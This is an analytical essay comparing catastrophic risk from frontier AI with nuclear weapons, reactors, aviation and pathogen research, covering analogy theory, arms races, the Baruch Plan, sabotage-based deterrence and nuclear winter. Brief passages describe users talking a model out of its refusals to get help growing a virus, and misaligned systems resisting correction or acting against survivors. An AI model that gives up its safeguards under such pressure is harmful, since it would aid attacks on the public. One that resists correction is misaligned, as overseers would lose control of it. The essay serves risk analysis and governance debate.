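# Comparing existential vulnerabilities in frontier AI safety with other catastrophic technological risks

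## What is being compared, and what an analogy can show

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many researchers and some governments think these systems could cause a disaster at least as large as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. No AI disaster of that size has happened, so people who have to judge the danger argue from nuclear weapons, reactors, aircraft and laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, which have longer records.

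People who compare frontier AI with other dangerous technologies often talk past each other because they have different harms in mind, from an accident that kills thousands to human extinction. They also want different things from an analogy, such as a vivid image or a treaty to copy. The terms need to be clear before the comparisons can be assessed.

### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which humanity can recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could never recover.

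The distinction comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each would suffer. A risk is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become.

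Bostrom classes even some horrific events as endurable rather than existential, because humanity could eventually recover from them. His examples include a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not count as existential, but an all-out war between the United States and Russia might.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) widened the scope to all or almost all future generations and specified that the extinction must be premature. The word "premature" addresses a problem with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species. As Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. Bostrom's revision also covers futures in which people survive but never develop very far, or develop into something irreparably bad.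 *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives the shortest definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and names three ways this could happen: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Because the loss must be permanent, a new dark age that eventually ended would not qualify.

There are two reasons to distinguish existential catastrophes from other global catastrophes, one moral and one practical. For the moral reason, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw a far bigger one between the two wars, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and their descendants might have another billion years. His ranking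 depends on giving weight to future lives, and many people give them less weight than he did. The practical reason doesn't depend on that premise. After a global catastrophe, the survivors can find out what went wrong and change it. Existential risks, as Ord says, allow no second chances, so people have to manage them by foresight instead of trial and error.

Every disaster on record has been recoverable for humanity as a whole, since people are still here to keep the record. Hiroshima, Chernobyl and the influenza of 1918 can therefore show how disasters start and spread, but not how one becomes unrecoverable. A comparison that ends in extinction needs another basis for that last step.

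The lower boundary is looser. Global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what could end humanity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a rough threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

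For a town on a river behind a weak levee, the hazard is the flood, which could do the harm. The vulnerability is the weakness in the levee that lets the water through, and the exposure is the people and buildings the water can reach. A disaster requires all three. The same flood does no harm if the levee is sound, or if the levee breaks but there are only empty fields behind it.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, take these terms from disaster research and write risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. They give no units, so the formula serves mainly to make the point about the empty fields, that if one factor is zero, so is the risk. They allow for exceptions, because some conceivable hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable, are so large that no protection would matter.

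A safety gap is a known difference between the protection a system needs and the protection it has. If engineers know that a river can rise five metres and that its levee holds back only four, the missing metre is a safety gap. An undiscovered rotten core in the levee would be a vulnerability but not yet a safety gap. How much the missing metre matters depends on what lies behind the levee, such as a second embankment, an evacuation plan, or a country that can send boats and later rebuild. An existential vulnerability is a weakness with nothing behind it that would reliably keep the hazard from becoming an existential catastrophe. Few levees have had such a weakness, and people disagree about whether frontier AI has one.

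In one possible safety gap, a frontier AI developer's testers find that a new model can give expert help with growing a dangerous virus, and that a patient user can talk the model out of its refusals. The virus is the hazard, the unreliable refusals are the vulnerability, and everyone the virus could infect is the exposure. (Chin would place the hazard a step earlier, in the model's biological skill, since the same skill can serve medical research or an attack.) The developer knows what protection the model needs and that its current safeguards fall short.

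That example belongs to misuse, one of two broad routes from frontier AI to catastrophe. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the system helps, working as the person wants. The other route is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It would typically begin with misalignment, where the system pursues aims or acts in ways its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment is a repairable fault while someone can still switch the system off, and it becomes loss of control when repair is no longer possible. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. Developers already test for both misuse and loss of control. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of agreed concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

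The routes to catastrophe call for different comparisons. We can learn something about AI misuse from the theft of a pathogen, but almost nothing about an AI system that resists correction. Chin also notes that writers on extinction from AI mostly describe it vaguely, with few step-by-step accounts of how present systems could lead to it. Comparisons of AI with a bomb or a reactor therefore set a vaguely described risk against a well-documented one.

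### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the common form of arguments by analogy. A familiar case, the source, resembles a less familiar one, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, so the target probably, or at least plausibly, has it too. In 1785 Thomas Reid reasoned this way about the planets. Like the Earth, they circle the sun, take their light from it and turn on their axes, and several have moons, so he thought it not unreasonable to believe that they too had inhabitants.

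Counting similarities and subtracting differences does not show how strong an argument from analogy is. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments, yet nobody should conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Extra similarity can even weaken the argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could have existed on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than ancient Mars and so more like Antarctica, but cold works against life, so ancient Mars is more likely to have supported it.

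In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse drew the distinction that explains these cases. If the two sides of an analogy are set out in columns, with matching features side by side, the horizontal relations are the similarities between the two sides, and the vertical relations connect the features within each side. Hesse required some observable similarity, but the argument depended mainly on her other two conditions. The vertical relations in the source must be causal, and the target must not be known to lack any essential property or cause found in the source. Reid's columns match well horizontally, but they include no account of how turning on an axis or having a moon produces inhabitants.

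Paul Bartha's later account keeps Hesse's emphasis but loosens her rules. It requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred feature. This connection need not be causal; in mathematics it is a proof. The account also requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it (a "critical disanalogy").

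Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon passes this test. Through a telescope, he saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth this happens at sunrise, when peaks catch the light while the valleys are still in shadow. He inferred that the moon has mountains and made a reasonable estimate of their height. The moon differs from the Earth in many ways, and the argument uses hardly any similarities. But the link between the points of light and mountains is clear, because high ground catches slanting light first, and nothing suggested that light and shadow behave differently on the moon.

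The analogy between heat and a fluid failed, even though it was extremely influential in the theory of how heat spreads and the mathematics of the two match. A fluid is conserved, so what leaves one place must turn up in another, but physicists discovered that heat is not. For Hesse, this ruled out the analogy, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. The encyclopedia criticizes her for judging differences without asking what the analogy was for, and the criticism seems right. Whether a difference is critical or harmless depends on the conclusion being drawn. For example, the difference between AI as software and a bomb as hardware hardly matters to the conclusion that rival states may race to get the technology first, but it may be fatal to the conclusion that inspectors can find and count it.

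Hesse's demand for a known cause was too strict in one respect, because an analogy can suggest a useful experiment without one. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he thought it might attract lightning too. He knew of no mechanism that tied this attraction to the other twelve properties, only that they went together in the fluid, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Pharmacologists reasoned similarly in the 1930s about the drug meperidine. It made the tails of mice curl in an S, as only morphine had done before, so they thought it might also relieve pain. Trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did.

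In both stories, the analogy gave people a reason to take the idea seriously, and a test then settled whether it was right. Nobody can run that test for an existential catastrophe. Small failures and laboratory trials may substitute for part of it, though how much is disputed. On the questions they leave open, we have to rely on the analogy without an experiment like Franklin's, so this is where failing to check whether the similarities support the conclusion does the most damage.

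### Four uses of an analogy

People use analogies to frame a problem, make predictions, transfer a policy or give a warning. How similar the two cases must be depends on the purpose.

Framing a problem means suggesting what sort of thing it is, and so who should deal with it. Even a loose likeness can influence people's judgments. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, describes a 2011 experiment on metaphors for crime. Most participants recommended law-and-order measures, but the majority was smaller among those who read about crime as a "virus" than among those who read about it as a "beast". The virus group put more emphasis on measures in the style of public health. Frames also leave out parts of a problem. Calling an AI system a "product" makes product-safety law look like the natural remedy, but that law may miss the risks that arise while a developer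 is still building the system.

A prediction requires far more, because the connection that produced the outcome in the source must also operate in the target, as it did with Galileo's mountains. In the strictest cases, equations of the same form govern both, which is why engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. No one has such equations for AI and any earlier technology, so predictions about AI from history are closer to Franklin's than to the engineers'.

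Transferring a policy is harder still, because the reason the policy works has to carry over along with the danger. Courts regularly face this problem when they decide whether to extend a rule to a new case. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable when a customer fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would do harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. Judges later extended the rule to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to fall. They refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The crane resembled the lift far more than the ginger beer did, but the chance to inspect mattered more than the resemblance.

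An analogy can support a warning if something went wrong in the earlier case and could go wrong in the same way in the new one. It doesn't show how likely that failure is or how to prevent it. Sometimes the lesson lies in the differences between the cases, as when a measure that worked before depended on conditions the new case lacks. Hatz (2025) makes a similar point about 43 works on AI and nuclear technology in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, arguing that cautionary lessons require much less similarity between the cases than borrowed policies do.

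Political leaders shift from one use of analogy to another, sometimes with grave consequences. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study how the United States decided to fight in Vietnam. He argues that historical precedents shaped the officials' thinking, rather than just justifying policies they had already chosen, and that three of them can account for the choices made: the Korean War, the Munich agreement of 1938, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954.

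At Munich, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he soon took more. When President Lyndon Johnson was weighing a massive intervention in Vietnam, he wrote a note that began "To give in = another Munich" and named Thailand as the next place to fall. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) recounts that Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, but failed to persuade him. Munich supports a warning that concessions can invite further aggression. Johnson's note turned that warning into a prediction about South-East Asia, which then became an argument for war. The prediction needed evidence that North Vietnam had ambitions and means like those of Hitler's Germany, but the analogy rested on assuming this similarity.

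One war cannot show how often analogies mislead, and judging them by a decision that ended in defeat will make them look less reliable than they are on average. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* nevertheless blames analogical reasoning itself, which it says has the same weaknesses whether one is choosing a restaurant for a date or deciding to invade Iraq. That seems too sweeping, since Galileo also reasoned by analogy. Johnson failed to check whether the link between the two cases held, though Mansfield's objections gave him reason to.

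### The rival comparisons

There are six competing views about which comparison fits frontier AI, and a person can hold more than one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), for example, compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to the personal computer and the internet in the way it spreads. The views conflict when someone has to decide how alarmed to be about AI and what to do about it.

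- Frontier AI is like nuclear weapons: rivals race for a decisive capability that could ruin them all.
- It is like nuclear power and aviation, dangerous industries that engineers and regulators learned to make much safer.
- It is like dangerous biological research, where a single leak or a published recipe can spread beyond recall.
- The danger lies mainly in society's own weaknesses, which could turn even a moderate shock into a collapse.
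- AI is an ordinary technology, and the long record of exaggerated fears about new inventions counts against alarm.
- No earlier technology is close enough to serve as a guide.

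## The view that frontier AI is like nuclear weapons

People who liken frontier AI to nuclear weapons point out that in both cases the harm could reach everyone, the same knowledge has peaceful and military uses, rival states fear falling behind, and some of the scientists involved saw the danger early. They draw opposite conclusions from these parallels. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recalls that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China wanted a race to advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. Others cite the same history to argue for treaties, inspections or a slower pace.

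### Foresight, rivalry and the scale of harm

In the best-known version of the comparison, hundreds of leading figures in AI research signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that Elon Musk has called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. The 2023 statement is about priorities, and someone could sign it while believing that an AI disaster would look nothing like a nuclear war, so it doesn't support applying any particular nuclear remedy to AI.

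AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use, meaning they have peaceful and violent applications. Nuclear reactions can generate electricity for a city or destroy it. Klyman and Piliero give the example of an AI system that helps scientists make new drug compounds and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) assembles the detailed record behind the parallel with the early scientists. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus. He saw that it might lead to a bomb, and gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When news of fission broke in 1939, he persuaded Enrico Fermi in New York to hold back some results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published theirs. Szilard then helped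 bring the bomb to President Roosevelt's attention. In July 1945, he and 69 others on the Manhattan Project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan knew the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. The petition went through James Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman.

Szilard's story shows that people at the front of a field can recognise a danger years before governments do. The physicists' estimates were much less reliable. In May 1939 Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions readily. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated "something like a pound or two". The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. A 1941 British report underestimated the cost of the uranium plants more than fortyfold. If AI researchers resemble the physicists, their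 alarm is good evidence that something dangerous is possible, but poor evidence about when it will arrive or what it will cost.

Ord also draws a lesson from Soviet spies, who obtained perhaps 10,000 pages on the Allied bomb. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Some people have proposed that AI developers build powerful systems first and work out safety and control just before the systems reach general intelligence. Ord replies that even with security as tight as at the secret Los Alamos laboratory, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety work. He concedes that only the Soviets spied so well, and that they had unusual help from communist sympathisers in the West.

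The first nuclear race was partly a mistake. Many of the scientists joined it to get the bomb before Hitler, but the German programme never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Einstein later said that had he known it would fail, he "would have done nothing". Ord still thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew at the time. That makes the precedent more worrying for AI, because sensible people with good motives can race against a rival who is making little progress. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

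### The chain reaction in "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* is a July 2026 statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are concerned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

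Some signatories mention nuclear weapons in their personal comments, though the statement itself does not. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a race towards the point where AI's ability to create better AI becomes critical, "just like a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

Gao's comparison is better than most because it includes a mechanism. In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons from one fission cause others. The reaction grows exponentially if each fission causes more than one other on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. Similarly, AI systems that improve AI research would produce better systems, which would improve the research further. This process could run away if each round of improvement made the next at least as large or as quick, but it could fade if discoveries became harder to find or researchers had to wait for more chips.

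In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published the number of neutrons released per fission, which was high enough for a chain reaction. AI researchers have no equally conclusive measurement, and the signatories themselves say the acceleration is hard to predict. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. That figure shows how much work the company has automated, but not how much extra progress each gain produces.

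Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all of them slowed down, but any company that slows alone loses. It also gives two reasons against slowing: about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and American companies and policymakers fear handing the lead to China. Support for a slowdown has grown nonetheless. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the petition's language, and in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distrusts the sudden consensus because he considers near-universal agreement a bad sign for rational decision-making.

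### What researchers take from nuclear history

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed fall into four problem areas. Some cover the early development of a transformative technology, especially the years when scientists knew a bomb was possible but had not yet built one. Others cover international security, including deterrence and races between states. A third group covers international institutions and often discusses whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The newest group draws lessons about domestic safety rules from reactor regulation and other risky industries.

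Hatz thinks the nuclear analogy can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons. Besides offering cautionary lessons, nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. One work in the review, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the logic of nuclear arms races and patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. That result depends on how well the model describes AI companies and governments, not on whether chips resemble uranium.

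However, the review's method favours the analogy. Hatz selected works that drew explicitly on a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison is useless would seldom qualify. We therefore can't infer from the 43 works how many experts think nuclear history is a good guide, although the works do show how people can use it. Even within this sample, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

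### The failure of the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and influential people in its government seriously considered giving up that monopoly. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts, proposed an international body that would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violators.

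Before presenting the plan to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, the American representative, added penalties for violators that no great power could veto. He opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Soviet Union answered within days with a plan of its own, and negotiations had failed by the end of the year. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the Soviets objected that they would have to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that America would eventually disarm. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The IAEA, a much weaker body than the one Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted, was founded in 1957.

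Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that when a technology seems to threaten everyone's existence, radical schemes for control can win broad support, even from hard-headed officials, but that this support can be shallow or cynical. By mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union expected different things, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945, so even a better-drafted plan would probably have failed.

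An earlier approach might have done better. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it. He won over Roosevelt, but Churchill refused. Ord thinks that, in hindsight, telling them would have risked little, because Soviet spies already had access to the technology. He is less sure that it would have prevented the Cold War.

When a leading country asks its rivals to accept limits and inspections first, they suspect it of trying to lock in its advantage, and this problem applies to AI almost unchanged. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, blame this suspicion for the Soviet rejection. They contrast that rejection with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

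Some differences make an AI agreement look even harder to reach. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology, and Hiroshima had made the danger vivid to the negotiators of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add much less strategic value once a country has enough to strike back after an attack. They see no such plateau for AI, so a country that is ahead has less reason to stop. One difference favors an agreement, since they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946. They also warn against relying on a single case, because one large shock could have changed its outcome.

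### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by attacking first. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a counterpart for superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, lay out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

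1. A country with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it dominated its rivals, perhaps even defeating their nuclear deterrents.
2. The rivals could not trust a promise that it would not do so.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without human involvement. This could also cause a loss of control, which would threaten friends and enemies alike.
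4. Frontier AI projects are easy to disrupt. Their data centres are large, hot and hard to put underground, their security is weak, and their chips come through fragile supply chains.
5. Rivals would therefore threaten sabotage, beginning with milder measures such as cyberattacks and moving up, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres.
6. Since each country expects this, none attempts a dash for superintelligence, and all have a reason to accept inspections.

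MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to attack before a rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this and offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all have them. This difference affects whether a threat to bomb a data centre would be believable or safe.

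Critics have attacked several of the steps. One problem is that deterrence requires countries to see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country could miss a breakthrough until it is too late, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that their proposals for inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are right that the danger predates their plan, but that doesn't show that deterrence would work in spite of it.

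Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, question whether the threat gives a country any reason not to race, since it would lose its AI programme whether it raced or obeyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing also requires heavy spending to protect the project, reveals the country's intentions and risks further escalation. David Abecassis argues that if AI research took off within days or weeks, rivals would have no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections put the takeoff at months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals, for instance, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be.

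A harder problem is that MAIM works best if AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit MAIM's supporters. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which requires good security against theft. These two aims are in tension, although developers might manage to guard their models closely while leaving the power supply exposed.

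Delaney breaks the forecast into three parts and estimates the probability of each. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that America would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that the whole forecast is right. These are personal estimates, and the Cold War provides no figures for them, but they show that a conclusion can be probably false even when each step towards it is plausible.

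Strategists draw different lessons from the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain open to disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry, but recommends making AI systems more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Because both camps appeal to nuclear stability, that appeal is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

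### Plutonium, chips and model weights

Nuclear controls depend heavily on materials that are hard to make and possible to count. IAEA inspectors use the term "significant quantity" for roughly the amount that could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Producing the material is also the main obstacle to building a weapon. Separating uranium-235 took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while all the scientific work took 8 per cent.

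Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to fissile material. Developers need large numbers of them to train a frontier model, and few countries can make them. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Baker (2023), a study included in Hatz's review, examines past successes and failures in verifying nuclear agreements. It argues that verifying an AI agreement might be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and prepare the technical methods and institutions in advance.

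Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from weighing plutonium. Physics fixes how much plutonium can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but no fixed number of chips makes an AI system dangerous, and the number needed for a given capability falls as chips and training methods improve. Chips are also harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Power reactors can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so inspectors can use the presence of those materials to distinguish civilian programs from possible weapons programs. Harmless and dangerous uses of AI are harder to distinguish this way because a hospital and an attacker can use the same chips, and often the same model.

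The biggest difference is that a trained model can be copied, whereas each nuclear bomb needs its own supply of plutonium. A model's weights, the numbers it has learned, are stored in files, and anyone with access to them can make any number of working copies. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove many safeguards by training a model a little further, and that models one generation behind the frontier are often free to download.

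Through espionage, the Soviets had very detailed information on the American plutonium bomb by October 1945, but they still had to build an industry to make the plutonium and did not test a bomb of their own until 1949. By contrast, someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than its developer used in training. Chip controls could therefore limit who trains the next frontier model and who can run a great many copies, but they could not recall a model that had already spread.

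Control of nuclear materials was never complete either. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord points out that low-grade ore is so plentiful that they could not have kept such control for long, but it hindered the Soviets for a few years. Chip controls may deserve to be judged the same way, by how much time they provide and what people do with it.

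### Whether nuclear war is itself existential

Anyone who argues that AI is an existential danger because it resembles nuclear weapons has to assume that nuclear weapons are an existential danger. The bombs of 1945 were not powerful enough to be one. The Hiroshima bomb had killed about 140,000 people after five months, compared with about 100,000 killed in the conventional raid on Tokyo in March 1945. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but people who now argue that nuclear weapons could cause extinction mainly cite what a war fought with large arsenals might do to the climate.

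In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues popularised the theory of nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

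These estimates depend on how much of each city burns and how high the smoke rises. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot reached the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory dispute the study's assumptions about fuel and fire. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found that large uncertainties remain, from the fires and smoke to the effects on food and society.

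Even if 5 billion people died, a few billion would survive, and climate models can't show whether they could rebuild. A large nuclear war would certainly be a global catastrophe, and it might be an existential one. Because that existential danger is not established, comparing AI to nuclear weapons can't establish that AI poses one. The case for extinction from AI has to rest on features of AI itself. One candidate is that a misaligned system, unlike soot that eventually falls out of the sky, could continue to act against the survivors.

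*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, likens present AI dangers to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. It warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. On this view, a nuclear comparison can still be useful if it does not present the danger as a single explosion.

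### The critics' case

Gibbons accepts one parallel, which is that individuals hold great power in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But nuclear weapons could kill multitudes in half an hour, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it. A *Foreign Affairs* article that Gibbons quotes argues more strongly that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, general and improvable technology. Deterrence works on a handful of identifiable governments but offers little protection against a scattered population of anonymous users. Gibbons does not dismiss the dangers of AI, and wants to give the US government time to address them.

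The most common objection is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this difference is so fundamental that AI policy built on the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed. A country can give up nuclear weapons with little effect on its economy, but strict limits on AI would affect medicine, software and many other fields. Control of AI is also more dispersed. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

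Klyman and Piliero prefer restricting behaviour to restricting the technology. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but limited dangerous manoeuvres. They still draw on one nuclear precedent, in which the Americans shared with the Soviets the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, because each side was safer if the other had them. Competitors might share AI safety methods for the same reason. But Ding (2024), also in Hatz's review, finds that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, since each side risks revealing sensitive information.

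The objection that AI is general-purpose is powerful against any plan to control AI as a whole, but weaker against rules for a specific activity, such as the largest training runs or fully automated AI research. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, and governments put special controls on enrichment and plutonium separation. Hickey (2024), also in the review, draws a similar lesson from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and urges engineers to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. If inspectors could distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary computing, much of nuclear policy might apply to AI. Otherwise they would have to police computing in general, which nuclear inspectors never had to attempt.

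## The view that frontier AI is like nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear fission is used in about 400 power reactors as well as in bombs, and people who compare frontier AI to reactors or airliners are more hopeful than people who compare it to the bomb. Both groups consider the technology hazardous, but the first group thinks engineers and regulators can reduce the risk, as they did in nuclear power and aviation. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculate that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

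*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) attributes part of the improvement in safety in such industries to risk modelling, which means tracing each path from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe the harm is. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts also made flying safer, so nobody can say how much risk modelling contributed.

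### Robinson's case against trial and error

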